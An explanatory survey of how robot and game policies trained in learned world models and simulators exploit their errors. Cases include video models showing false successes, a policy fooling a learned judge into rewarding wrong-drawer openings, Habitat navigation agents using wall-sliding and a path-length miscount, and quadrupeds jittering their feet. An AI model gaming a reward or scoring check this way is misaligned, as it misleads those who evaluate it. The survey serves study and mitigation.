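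At a temperature of 1.30, the average score in the game dropped by 339 steps to 753, just above the threshold for solving the task. The agent had learned a more cautious strategy, and its results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556. This setting also had the smallest gap of the five between average scores in the simulator and in the game. A simulator can therefore predict a policy's score almost perfectly and still produce a worse policy than a simulator whose prediction is off by 174 steps.

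The scores inside the world model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so they could not be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. That required testing in the actual game, which the world model had replaced during training, although 100 rollouts per setting were enough. Raising the temperature also did not correct the model's errors, such as getting the number of monsters wrong. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the current controller plays the actual game, the new recordings are used to improve the model, and training resumes inside it.

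### Robot policies trained on generated video

In 2025 and 2026, several robotics groups built larger versions of this setup. The predictive network is now usually a video model that generates the next camera images from the robot's actions. The policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy first learns by imitating human demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning on generated video. Another network, or an added part of the video model, judges whether the video shows success. *WMPO* (2025) is an early system of this type.

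These models typically err by showing a robot's actions succeeding when they would actually fail. *VLAW* (2026) attributes this over-optimism to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. The clearest examples in *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) are near misses, in which the gripper passes just beside an object but the video shows it picking the object up. The *Doom* model's training data had the opposite imbalance. Random play lasted only about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained many deaths and little skilled play.

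*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured the bias on 484 failed attempts from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. A model tuned on the benchmark's official data predicted a success-like outcome for 80 percent of them. On a physical arm, the figure was 90 percent for a model tuned only on successful demonstrations. Training on failures with verified outcomes lowered the LIBERO figure to an average of 38 percent and the physical-arm figure to 33 percent.

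### Whether the policies exploited false successes

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct report. The researchers started with policies trained on 5 to 10 demonstrations and improved them by reinforcement learning in two video models. One model was trained on human demonstrations and the other on 30 hours of "play", in which a robot followed varied machine-written instructions without supervision and often slipped, collided or missed. The researchers tested each saved version of a policy in 20 trials on a real robot.

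Training in the play model raised real success rates by up to 65 percent. In the demonstration model, the gains were smaller and training became unstable. The policy began to "hack" the model in cases where the model missed failures, and real success fell. Prolonged training could also fit a policy to the model's small errors in depth or contact, so that it kept improving in the model while getting worse on the robot. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest using real rollouts to decide when to stop training. With 20 trials, the 95 percent margin of error on a success rate near one half is about ±22 percentage points, so this check would catch a collapse but could miss a slow decline.

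Yin and colleagues also found that random variation in the video model's predictions helped policies cope with unfamiliar starting positions, which is consistent with the benefit of a higher temperature in the *Doom* experiment. Several policies that had partly collapsed into exploiting the model still worked well on the robot. The researchers suspect that the exploited situations never arise in reality, so whatever the policy learned to do in them has little effect. If so, a policy can learn both an exploit and a real skill in the same training run, and nonsensical behavior in the model is not enough to predict how the robot will perform.

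Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, found the problem by plotting the policy's success rate during training in both the video model and LIBERO, the conventional simulator that the video model was meant to copy. LIBERO served the same purpose as the original game did for Ha and Schmidhuber. The success rate in the video model kept rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The team then collected new rollouts from the improved policy and retrained the video model on them, after which the two curves agreed better.

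Another comparison tested whether data from the improved policy helped more than additional data from the original one. A video model trained on 1,500 rollouts of the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8 percent on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more rollouts of the same policy raised this to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. The extra rollouts of the original policy added little, like the extra recordings of ordinary walking in the humanoid example.

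Data from the policy's own failures may not be enough either. *World Models Dream of Success* compared models trained on fresh failures of the policy with models trained on an equal number of counterfactual failures, in which altered actions were executed to verify that they failed. The model trained on counterfactual failures scored successes 0.124 higher than failures on average, compared with only 0.014 for the model trained on the policy's own failures. These results do not contradict those from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, because this experiment measures how well a model distinguishes successes from failures, while their figures measure the trained policy.

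### Exploiting the judge

A policy can also exploit the network that scores it. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a policy to open a particular drawer, using a learned judge called Robometer to score the camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own task-completion signal instead, only successes increased. The effect appeared again with a second judge and on a physical robot.

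The judge scored successes above wrong-drawer attempts. But most of the original policy's failures made little progress and scored far below both, so training replaced them with more successes and more wrong-drawer attempts. The success rate rose, so someone who tracked only that number would have missed the new fault. The researchers found it by sorting the failures by type. They also note that the scores of the original policy's attempts are enough to predict this shift before training.

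### Real gains despite false successes

Training in a world model often works, even though the model is wrong in places. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action policy in a video model, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o judging success. They then tested three policies on a physical robot: the trained policy, the same policy before reinforcement learning, and one trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of that robot. Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

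| Task | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The video model did better on three of the four tasks, although its training set did not include those tasks and SIMPLER's training set contained digital copies of the test scenes. The comparison does not isolate simulator quality, because the rewards also differed. The reward in SIMPLER gave partial credit because the starting policy completed too few tasks there for a pass-or-fail reward to work.

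Other groups report gains of varying size on hardware. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues raised average success across three tasks on one robot arm from 51.1 to 80.0 percent, with 30 trials per task. WMPO reached 64.5 percent. On a less precise arm, their method raised average success only from 15.5 to 28.9 percent. Liu and colleagues alternated twice between training the policy and updating the video model, and gained 36.7 and 26.6 points on two tasks. *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose world model predicts touch as well as images, raised one policy's average success from 59.1 to 67.5 percent. With an improved model, the average rose to 70.8 percent, but success on one of the four tasks fell from 90.0 to 86.6 percent.

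These gains were measured on robots, so false successes can't have inflated them. But they don't measure how much of each policy's score inside the world model was false. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring that by comparing predicted and actual outcomes on 50 samples from each of eight tasks. The predicted reward was right 87 percent of the time, but that average may not hold for a policy that has since trained on those rewards.

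The same difficulty limits a reassuring result in *Rollback* (2026). The paper replayed the recorded actions from eight failed real-robot attempts five times each in its world model, and the judge reported no success in any of the 40 replays. But the model had trained on those attempts, and the replays repeated fixed actions. A policy under training could search for actions that the model gets wrong.

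### Penalizing doubtful predictions

Another remedy lowers the reward where the world model is likely to be wrong. The four-legged robot system that Singh audited uses five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh found that disagreement ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but badly understated their size. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty based on disagreement steers the policy away from where the model's errors are largest, but it may be too small to cancel the reward the policy gains from an error.

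The system also shares a weakness with the *Doom* model. A separate network determines when the simulated robot has fallen, just as the predictive network in *Doom* determined when the player had died. The fall network was trained only on recorded states, but during policy training it has to classify states that the model predicted.

More accurate predictions did not reliably produce better policies either. Singh made 18 copies of the published model and trained each a little further on data from the physics model later used to test the policies. All 18 predicted the physics model's behavior more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original could walk in the physics model, but 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed there.

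## Navigation robots that slid along walls

The errors in the *Doom* model and the video models came largely from gaps in their training data. Hand-written simulators also have errors. A well-documented one is a collision rule in Habitat, a Facebook AI Research program in which simulated robots navigate 3D scans of real buildings. In spring 2019, Habitat's developers held a public contest in which each entry had to steer a robot through an unfamiliar building to a point given by its distance and direction. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* (2019) records a winning score of 0.948 out of 1 for robots with color and depth cameras.

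In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, released that December and revised in 2020, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether such results would hold on a physical robot. They found that under the contest's settings, simulation poorly predicted which policies (called agents in this literature) would succeed on the robot. They attributed this largely to policies that had learned to slide along walls.

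### How a slide became a shortcut

At each step the agent moves forward 25 centimeters, turns, or declares that it has arrived. In Kadian and colleagues' trials, a run succeeded if the agent declared arrival within 20 centimeters of the goal.

Habitat keeps a simulated robot on a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where a cylinder the size of the robot fits (Pham, Luong and Le, *Successful but Unsafe*, 2026). It does not compute forces between the robot and a wall. When a forward step would end outside the mesh, the program moves the endpoint back onto it, so the robot slides along the obstacle. A 25-centimeter step into a wall at 45 degrees becomes a slide of about 18 centimeters. Video games commonly use this rule because it makes movement smooth for human players, and several other navigation simulators had adopted it. The physical robot in the study, a small wheeled machine called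 LoCoBot, has bump sensors that make it stop on contact.

The contest ranked entries by path efficiency, known as SPL (success weighted by path length):

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\,l_i)},$$

where N is the number of runs, S_i is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, l_i is the length of the shortest route, and p_i is the distance the agent traveled. An agent that always arrives but travels 12.5 meters where 10 would do scores 0.8.

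Habitat calculated p_i from the straight-line distance between the agent's positions before and after each step. This is exact for an ordinary step. But if one forward command slides the agent around the corner of a cabinet, 12 centimeters along one side and 12 along the next, the agent travels 24 centimeters and Habitat counts only 17, the length of a straight line through the cabinet. The measured path can therefore be shorter than the shortest possible route. The maximum in the formula keeps any run from scoring above 1, but the uncounted distance at one corner still offsets a detour elsewhere.

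Sliding also let the agent avoid the extra steps needed to turn away from an obstacle. The exploit therefore used two modeling errors, one in the physics and one in the scoring code. Kadian and colleagues modified Habitat so that agents stopped on contact.

### Nine agents in a scanned room

The team trained nine agents on 72 scanned buildings, each for 500 million steps. Three agents received depth images, three received color images, and three received depth that another network had estimated from color images. For each type of input, one agent trained with sliding and perfectly accurate movements. The other two trained without sliding and with random movement errors, one at half strength and one at full strength.

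The researchers tested the agents in a lab room of 6.5 by 10 meters that none of them had seen in training. They set up cardboard boxes in three arrangements of increasing difficulty and scanned each one with a 3D camera to make a simulated replica. Every agent drove five routes in each arrangement, three times each, with the same starting points and goals in the room and in the replica. Half of the 810 runs were on the robot and took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, whereas simulated testing took less than a minute.

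The replica had the same floor plan as the real room, but errors in the copy could still make an agent score differently in simulation and reality. When the researchers deleted 5 percent of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces, the agreement between simulation and reality fell by 23 percent.

### The sim-to-real correlation coefficient

Kadian and colleagues measured that agreement with what they called the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If agent i scores s_i in simulation and r_i on the robot, and bars denote averages over the agents, then

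$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 if the agents' real scores, plotted against their simulated scores, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 if a higher simulated score doesn't predict a higher or lower real score.

| Measured in the replica | Sliding on | Sliding off |
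|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order by path efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The correlation for success was low because eight of the nine agents succeeded in almost every simulated run with sliding on, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. Like the *Doom* model at its lowest temperature, the replica made the task so easy that success rates there could not distinguish good agents from bad ones.

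The coefficient can be high even when the value gap is large. If every agent scored exactly 0.3 higher in simulation than on the robot, the coefficient would be 1. SRCC is therefore useful for choosing between policies, but deciding whether a robot is good enough to deploy also requires knowing the size of the gap. In this study, the coefficient was higher and the gap was smaller without sliding. The agents' path efficiency averaged 0.57 on the robot, compared with 0.67 in the replica with sliding and 0.52 in the replica without it.

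Aljalbout and colleagues list the coefficient among the field's evaluation metrics. Researchers who work with robot arms use it alongside measures of whether simulation ranks policies in the right order. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) adapts the coefficient to judge simulated objects, such as ones with hinges, by comparing success rates on each simulated object with those on its real counterpart.

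### New homes with the same collision rule

The contest guarded against overfitting in the standard way, by testing entries in buildings that were not available for training. Kadian and colleagues ran the same kind of test on unseen buildings from Gibson, the collection of scans that supplied the training scenes. The table gives path efficiency for all nine agents.

| Input | Training | Robot in lab | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | New homes, sliding on | New homes, sliding off |
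|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | sliding, no noise | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Estimated depth | sliding, no noise | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Color | sliding, no noise | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Depth | no sliding, half noise | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Depth | no sliding, full noise | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | no sliding, half noise | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
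| Estimated depth | no sliding, full noise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Color | no sliding, half noise | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Color | no sliding, full noise | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The three agents trained with sliding scored 0.56 to 0.66 in new homes with sliding on, but only 0.32 to 0.36 in the same homes with sliding off. The unfamiliar floor plans had not exposed their dependence on sliding, because the walls followed the same collision rule as in training. With sliding on, these three agents averaged 0.61 and the other six averaged 0.63, so a tester would have had little reason to prefer either group. With sliding off, the averages were 0.34 and 0.46.

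The value gap can be split to show which part a held-out test of scenes measures. Write J(scenes, rule) for an agent's simulated score in a set of scenes under a collision rule. Then

$$\begin{aligned}J(\text{old},\text{slide})-J_{\text{real}}=\;&\big[J(\text{old},\text{slide})-J(\text{new},\text{slide})\big]\\&+\big[J(\text{new},\text{slide})-J(\text{new},\text{stop})\big]\\&+\big[J(\text{new},\text{stop})-J_{\text{real}}\big].\end{aligned}$$

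The first bracket is the loss from moving to unfamiliar scenes, and the usual held-out test measures only this loss. The second is the contribution of sliding, which averaged 0.27 in the Gibson homes and 0.20 in the lab replica for the three agents trained with sliding. The third contains every other modeling error and can be measured only with a real robot. It averaged −0.04 in the lab for the same agents, so they did slightly better on the robot than in the replica with sliding turned off.

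### Agents trained with sliding did well on the robot

Turning sliding off also lowered the scores of the agents that had never trained with it, by an average of 0.17 in the Gibson homes, compared with 0.27 for those trained with it. Sliding helps any agent that bumps into things, even if it hasn't learned to do so on purpose, so only part of the lost score can come from a learned exploit.

Even the difference between 0.17 and 0.27 is hard to interpret, because all agents trained with sliding also trained without movement noise. Among the agents trained without sliding, those with half-strength noise lost 0.12 and those with full-strength noise lost 0.23, nearly as much as the sliding group. Including an agent trained with neither sliding nor noise would have separated the two effects, but the study did not do this.

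Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their own robot results are milder. The three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the other six. Among the color-camera agents, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61, while the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. The agents trained with sliding may have learned to exploit it, but they had also learned to navigate, and a room with a few large boxes may have given them little occasion to scrape along walls.

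The room may also explain why turning sliding off made simulation in the copy of the lab a better predictor of real lab scores, but simulation in the Gibson homes a worse one. Across the nine agents in the table, the correlation between real lab scores and Gibson scores is 0.74 with sliding on and only 0.24 with it off. Sliding is still unrealistic, but without it, collisions in cluttered homes lower scores heavily, which makes the Gibson runs a different test from driving around boxes in a lab. Only runs in real homes would show which Gibson scores better predict performance there.

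The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only nine agents. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and roughly 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. Each agent's real-world score comes from 45 runs, and Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) warn in *ObjectNav Revisited* that average path efficiency is noisy because a run that ends just outside the target radius scores zero.

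Kadian and colleagues also used the same nine agents and robot runs both to choose the corrected settings and to demonstrate the improvement. They tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of movement noise, 22 combinations in all, and kept the one with the highest SRCC. Choosing the best of 22 this way can inflate the measured improvement. The effect is probably small here, because the winning combination had no noise and so differed from the contest's settings only in the sliding rule, which the researchers already had reason to distrust. Testing new agents on the robot after fixing the settings would have been a cleaner check.

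### When sliding helps an agent learn

The good result of the color-camera agent has a later parallel. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained agents in Habitat to find the place where a given photograph was taken, and tested them in 14 unseen scenes. One design, a small network that learned to see and to move entirely through reinforcement learning, behaved as follows:

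| Trained | Tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% |
| With sliding, then briefly without | Without sliding | 65.7% |

The first two rows show the same agent, and sliding accounts for 29 points of its score. Even when tested without sliding, it beat the agent trained without sliding by 23 points. Monaci and colleagues found that an agent trained without sliding kept getting stuck. They suspect that it therefore rarely reached the last few meters of a route, where it would have learned to compare its camera view with the photograph. Training with sliding did not help a design that started with a pretrained vision network. When tested without sliding, that design reached 81.7 percent if it had trained without sliding, but only 59.5 percent if it had trained with it.

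An unrealistic simulator can therefore be useful for training but misleading for testing. It can mislead researchers about methods as well as about individual agents. In published results, the small network had reached 92 percent success and the pretrained design 94 percent, which suggested that pretraining was hardly necessary. Monaci and colleagues checked the code and found that the small network's result relied on Habitat's default setting, which allows sliding, while the pretrained design's code had turned sliding off. When they tested both designs without sliding, the results were 50 points apart.

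### What later contests changed

The Habitat team acted on the findings quickly. In AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), agents stopped on contact, no longer received their exact position, and had to cope with noise in their movements and cameras. The organizers also matched the simulated robot's size and camera to LoCoBot's. The best path efficiency fell from 0.948 to 0.21, with success in 28 percent of runs.

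Several rules changed at once, so the drop does not measure the effect of sliding alone. The two depth agents that Kadian and colleagues had trained without sliding still scored 0.53 and 0.59 in new homes with sliding off, which suggests that the other changes caused much of the drop. One of those changes, the added movement noise, was a doubtful way to make simulation predict reality better. The noise was based on measurements of a LoCoBot, but their study had found that simulation predicted the robot's performance best with that noise set to zero.

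The five leading teams in 2020 could also enter a separate contest with a real-robot phase. The point-to-point task continued in 2021 (Facebook AI, 2021). The 2022 challenge dropped it and kept only the search for objects such as chairs and beds (AI Habitat, *Habitat Challenge 2022*, 2022). The 2023 challenge modeled its agent on another commercial robot, Stretch, and replaced fixed steps with continuous speed commands to make transfer to hardware easier (AI Habitat, *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023*, 2023).

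Sliding remained common elsewhere. *Image2Sim* (2026), a newer navigation simulator, supports it. Pham and colleagues report that it is still standard in research on agents that follow spoken-style directions such as "go downstairs and turn left". Of the surveyed papers that report results on the usual benchmark, only three state which collision rule they used.

Pham and colleagues ran six published agents of this kind through 1,839 routes in unseen buildings, once with sliding and once without. Success rates were 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points lower without sliding. OmniNav, which ranked first with sliding, dropped from 67.5 to 31.4 percent and into third place. Contact with obstacles explains much of the loss. Among runs that succeeded with sliding, 44 to 91 percent of those that included a collision failed once sliding was off, compared with 11 to 42 percent of those without a collision.

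In many of the new failures, an agent pushed against an obstacle, failed to move, and kept pushing until it ran out of time or allowed decisions. Pham and colleagues added a guard program that blocks forward steps likely to collide and turns the agent toward open space. Without retraining the agents, the guard recovered 49 to 81 percent of the success that five of them had lost. A robot with a similar recovery routine might lose much less success than the agents did without sliding, although the researchers have not tried the guard on hardware.

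## Walking gaits that score well only in simulation

The navigation agents that learned to slide along walls still drove well on the LoCoBot, perhaps because a wheeled robot in an open room seldom touches anything. A walking robot has to push against the ground to move, so every simulated step depends on the simulator's contact code. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) names motor behavior and communication delays as the main reasons walking policies trained in simulation fail on hardware, and adds that errors in simulated ground contact also do significant harm.

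Between 2010 and 2013, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux developed the hypothesis that high simulated scores conflict with successful transfer to a real robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) summarizes their reasoning. Engineers who design a gait by hand usually know roughly where their simulator is unreliable and avoid those movements. An optimizer works without this information, and nothing prevents it from exploiting a badly modeled effect that raises the score. The researchers therefore expected the best simulated gaits to be fast, unstable movements that rely on unrealistic effects. If so, an engineer should deliberately choose a gait that scores somewhat lower in the simulator.

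### A gait with two parameters

Their robot was a small four-legged machine with eight motors, built from a hobby kit. Each motor i followed a sine wave that repeated once per second:

$$\alpha_i(t)=\frac{5\pi}{12}\Big(d_i\,p_1-p_2\sin(2\pi t-\varphi_i)\Big).$$

Here α_i is the commanded joint angle, p₁ sets the posture the leg swings around, and p₂ sets the size of the swing. The fixed values d_i and φ_i coordinate the legs and their upper and lower joints. The search could change only p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1. The score was the distance covered in 10 seconds. The gait used no sensors, so the robot could not react if a foot slipped.

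The researchers ran an evolutionary search in simulation ten times and tested the winning gait from each run on the robot. The winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in simulation but 411 on the robot, a gap of 883. Their distances were similar in simulation, with a standard deviation of 55 millimeters, but varied widely on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425.

Because the gaits had only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could also map the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one. In one corner of the map, gaits scored high in simulation and very badly on the robot. In another region, many gaits covered more than 900 millimeters both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned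 gaits, and the simulated and real movements looked well matched.

The map supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. The best distance was about 1,500 millimeters both in the simulator and on the robot, so fast gaits were possible in reality. But the simulator also gave high scores to a second group of gaits that the robot could not perform, and the simulated score did not distinguish the two groups.

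### Searching for a gait that transfers

The researchers' remedy, called the *transferability approach*, uses a few robot trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted. It has five steps:

1. Run a gait x in both worlds and measure the disparity between the two runs. For the quadruped, this was the summed squared distance between the simulated and real positions of the robot's center, D(x) = Σ_t ‖c_sim(t) − c_real(t)‖².
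2. Fit a model that predicts the disparity of untested gaits from their simulated behavior. The inputs were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's center and its final heading.
3. Search in simulation for gaits with a high score and a low predicted disparity. The search kept 40 gaits at a time and favored those that no other gait beat on both counts.
4. Every 20 generations, test one gait on the robot, choosing the one most unlike the rest, and update the model.
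5. After 200 generations, take the gait with the highest simulated score among those whose predicted transferability exceeds a chosen threshold.

The model in step 2 was a weighted average of the disparities measured so far,

$$\hat D(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,D(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\lVert b(x)-b(x_i)\rVert^{k}},$$

where x_i are the tested gaits, b(x) is the list of three behavior measurements, and k controls how quickly a trial's influence fades with distance. Suppose k is 2 and the robot has tried two gaits. One lies 1 unit from the new gait and had a disparity of 0.1, and the other lies 3 units away and had a disparity of 0.9. The weights are 1 and 1/9, so the prediction is 0.18.

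The search needs both objectives because a robot that stands still matches its simulation almost perfectly. Singh saw this problem with the four-legged robot trained in neural simulators. The policies from the two most heavily damaged copies of the original network never fell in the physics model because they stood in place and ignored every command.

One could instead use the robot trials to predict real distance directly. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder, since a model would have to learn the physics of a walking robot from a few runs. Predicting where a simulator fails may take only a simple rule. For instance, if simulated robots bounce unrealistically high off the ground, a limit on height identifies the bad gaits.

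*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that the quadruped needed 11 real trials. Accounts of the experiment differ slightly on how far the chosen gait walked in simulation.

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best in simulation | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Chosen compromise | 1.1 to 1.2 m | 1.09 m |

The researchers got a gait that walked more than two and a half times as far in reality by giving up roughly a tenth of the simulated distance. Access to hardware alone does not explain the improvement, because optimizing directly on the robot with 20 trials gave a worse gait, as did taking the gait that scored best in simulation and adjusting it over 10 steps on the robot. Two methods that used the trials to predict distance did no better than direct optimization.

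The compromise was still well short of the best real gait, at about 1.5 meters. The disparity model is also imperfect, and a search guided by its predictions can favor gaits whose disparity the model underestimates. The periodic robot trials limit this error but are too few to remove it. The model also gives the same prediction for different behaviors if their inputs match. For example, a robot that steps forward and one that glides on vibrating feet could have the same distance, height and heading. Mouret and colleagues mention that a threshold on frequency could easily rule out high-frequency gaits, but someone would first have to include frequency among the inputs.

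Other groups soon applied the approach to more complex robots. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues (2013) used it on a small humanoid in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. Cully and Mouret report that this work and a study on a six-legged robot each needed at most 25 physical tests. A later retrospective, *20 Years of Reality Gap*, argues that simulators should estimate how reliable each score is, so that a search can avoid behavior they model badly.

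Recent work also uses the disparity between simulation and reality to correct the simulator. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, compare the distributions of joint readings and commands in simulated and real rollouts. They don't need motion-capture cameras or have to match the two runs moment by moment. With under five minutes of robot data, they substantially reduced drift, even in a difficult two-legged walk.

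### Jittering feet on the Open Ant

The 2013 experiment shows that a search can end at gaits the robot cannot perform, but it does not isolate what those gaits exploited. The Open Ant provides a clearer case. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe this four-legged robot, a 1.2-kilogram physical version of a simulated creature that reinforcement learning researchers have long used as a benchmark. They also built a simulation of it in MuJoCo. The reward at each step is the distance the robot moves in the desired direction,

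$$r_t=(\mathbf p_t-\mathbf p_{t-1})\cdot\mathbf u_t,$$

where **p**_t is the robot's position and **u**_t is a unit vector in that direction. No term concerns how the legs move.

In early experiments, some policies earned high rewards by rapidly switching the motor commands between extremes, a pattern known as bang-bang control. This jittered the simulated robot's feet and moved it forward, but the physical robot could not reproduce the movement.

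On a level floor, friction at the feet is the only force that can push the robot forward. Over one cycle of vibration, the robot's forward momentum changes by

$$m\,\Delta v=\int_{\text{cycle}}F(t)\,dt,$$

where m is its mass and F is the total friction force along the direction of travel. When a foot sweeps backward it pushes the body forward, and when it sweeps forward it pushes the body back. If the foot presses equally hard on both strokes, the pushes roughly cancel. An ordinary step avoids this by lifting the foot for the return stroke.

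A simulator uses a formula to calculate how hard the foot presses on the floor. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, with adjustable settings for softness and damping. When the foot moves very rapidly, an error in these settings could make it press a little harder on every backward stroke than on every forward one, so the robot would advance slightly with each cycle. At 20 cycles per second, an advance of just 5 millimeters per cycle would amount to 10 centimeters per second. Lupu and colleagues do not report the simulated forces, so this account is a plausible reconstruction. It fits their repair, which was to change the softness and damping of the contacts until rapid commands no longer made the robot slide.

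Simulated motors can add to the problem. As *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) explains, policies trained with motors that respond instantly often come to rely on rapid changes of torque, which cause vibration on real machines. Lupu and colleagues found that their simulated motor controller reacted too aggressively and added a time constant of 0.12 seconds. If this works as a simple first-order lag with time constant τ, the motor reproduces a fraction

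$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}}$$

of a commanded movement at frequency f. That is 80 percent of a leg swing repeated once per second, but only 13 percent of a jitter at ten cycles per second. The lag thus leaves slow steps mostly intact while suppressing the jitter.

Retesting a jittering policy in the uncorrected simulator would only confirm its high score, because the same faulty contact code computes the position on which the reward depends. Once Lupu and colleagues knew about the fault, they wrote a better test, which sent high-frequency commands to the robot's motors and checked whether it drifted along the floor. This test can run entirely in simulation, but it covers only this one exploit, and the requirement that the robot stay put comes from knowledge of the hardware.

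### When more optimization hurts

The policies with the highest simulated scores do not always transfer worst. Lupu and colleagues trained more than 2,000 policies in simulation, without domain randomization (training across many variations of the simulator). They chose about ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly from 13 to 23 centimeters per second, and ran each on the robot for 10 minutes. All of them walked in the right direction. The fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot, so its score predicted its rank poorly but did not indicate that it would fail. The real ranking is rough, because each policy had a single run and some of the slower ones often got tangled in the robot's cable.

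*Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022) optimized the body and movements of a soft crawling robot together, then built the five best designs. Four of them beat a baseline design both in simulation and in reality. The design that scored highest in simulation also did well in physical tests, traveling 2.3 times as far as the baseline. Soft bodies are hard to simulate, but the search evidently settled on designs and movements that the simulator modeled well enough.

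A growing value gap does not by itself mean that a robot is getting worse. Since the simulated score S is the real score R plus the gap G, their changes during training obey

$$\Delta S=\Delta R+\Delta G.$$

Training raises S, so the real score falls only if the gap grows by more than S does. Early in training, a robot that keeps falling over can improve a lot by learning to stay upright, which raises both the simulated and real scores. Later, when little real improvement is possible, a larger share of any further gain in S may come from modeling errors. As in the earlier example of choosing among gaits, ordinary errors make the real score rise more slowly than the simulated one, while a large exploitable bug can make the real score fall.

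The quadruped experiment compared gaits at the end of the search, so it cannot show whether stopping sooner would have helped. Working with robot swarms, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) report the first observation of what they call *overdesign*, in which optimizing the control software in simulation beyond a certain point makes it perform worse in reality. They compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data.

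Stronger optimization in simulation can also fail to improve performance on real robots. IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes a comparison of popular methods for evolving neural-network controllers for swarms. Most did well in simulation, but on real robots the differences between them practically disappeared and all the results were unsatisfactory. The laboratory suggests that simpler design methods may transfer better because they fit the simulator less closely. Simplicity is not enough, though, since the quadruped's gait had only two parameters and the versions that scored best in simulation still failed.

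### Exploit or fragile gait

Mouret and colleagues give two explanations for the quadruped's failures. One is that the contact model computes foot slip inaccurately, which a search can exploit. The other is that unstable gaits are sensitive to small errors of any kind. If a deviation doubles every second, an error of 1 millimeter grows to about a meter in 10 seconds, whether or not the simulator's errors favored the gait. The average of 411 millimeters on the robot is compatible with either explanation.

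Small random changes to the simulated robot, such as pushes or slightly different masses, can expose a fragile gait because its score drops. An exploit may survive these changes, since feet that gain a little ground on every vibration could keep doing so after a push, as long as the contact code stays the same. The decisive check is to correct the suspected error and rescore the same policy without retraining, as Kadian and colleagues did when they turned off sliding. This requires a good guess about which error to correct. Lupu and colleagues had such a guess because they had seen the feet jitter, but they do not report new scores for the old policies.

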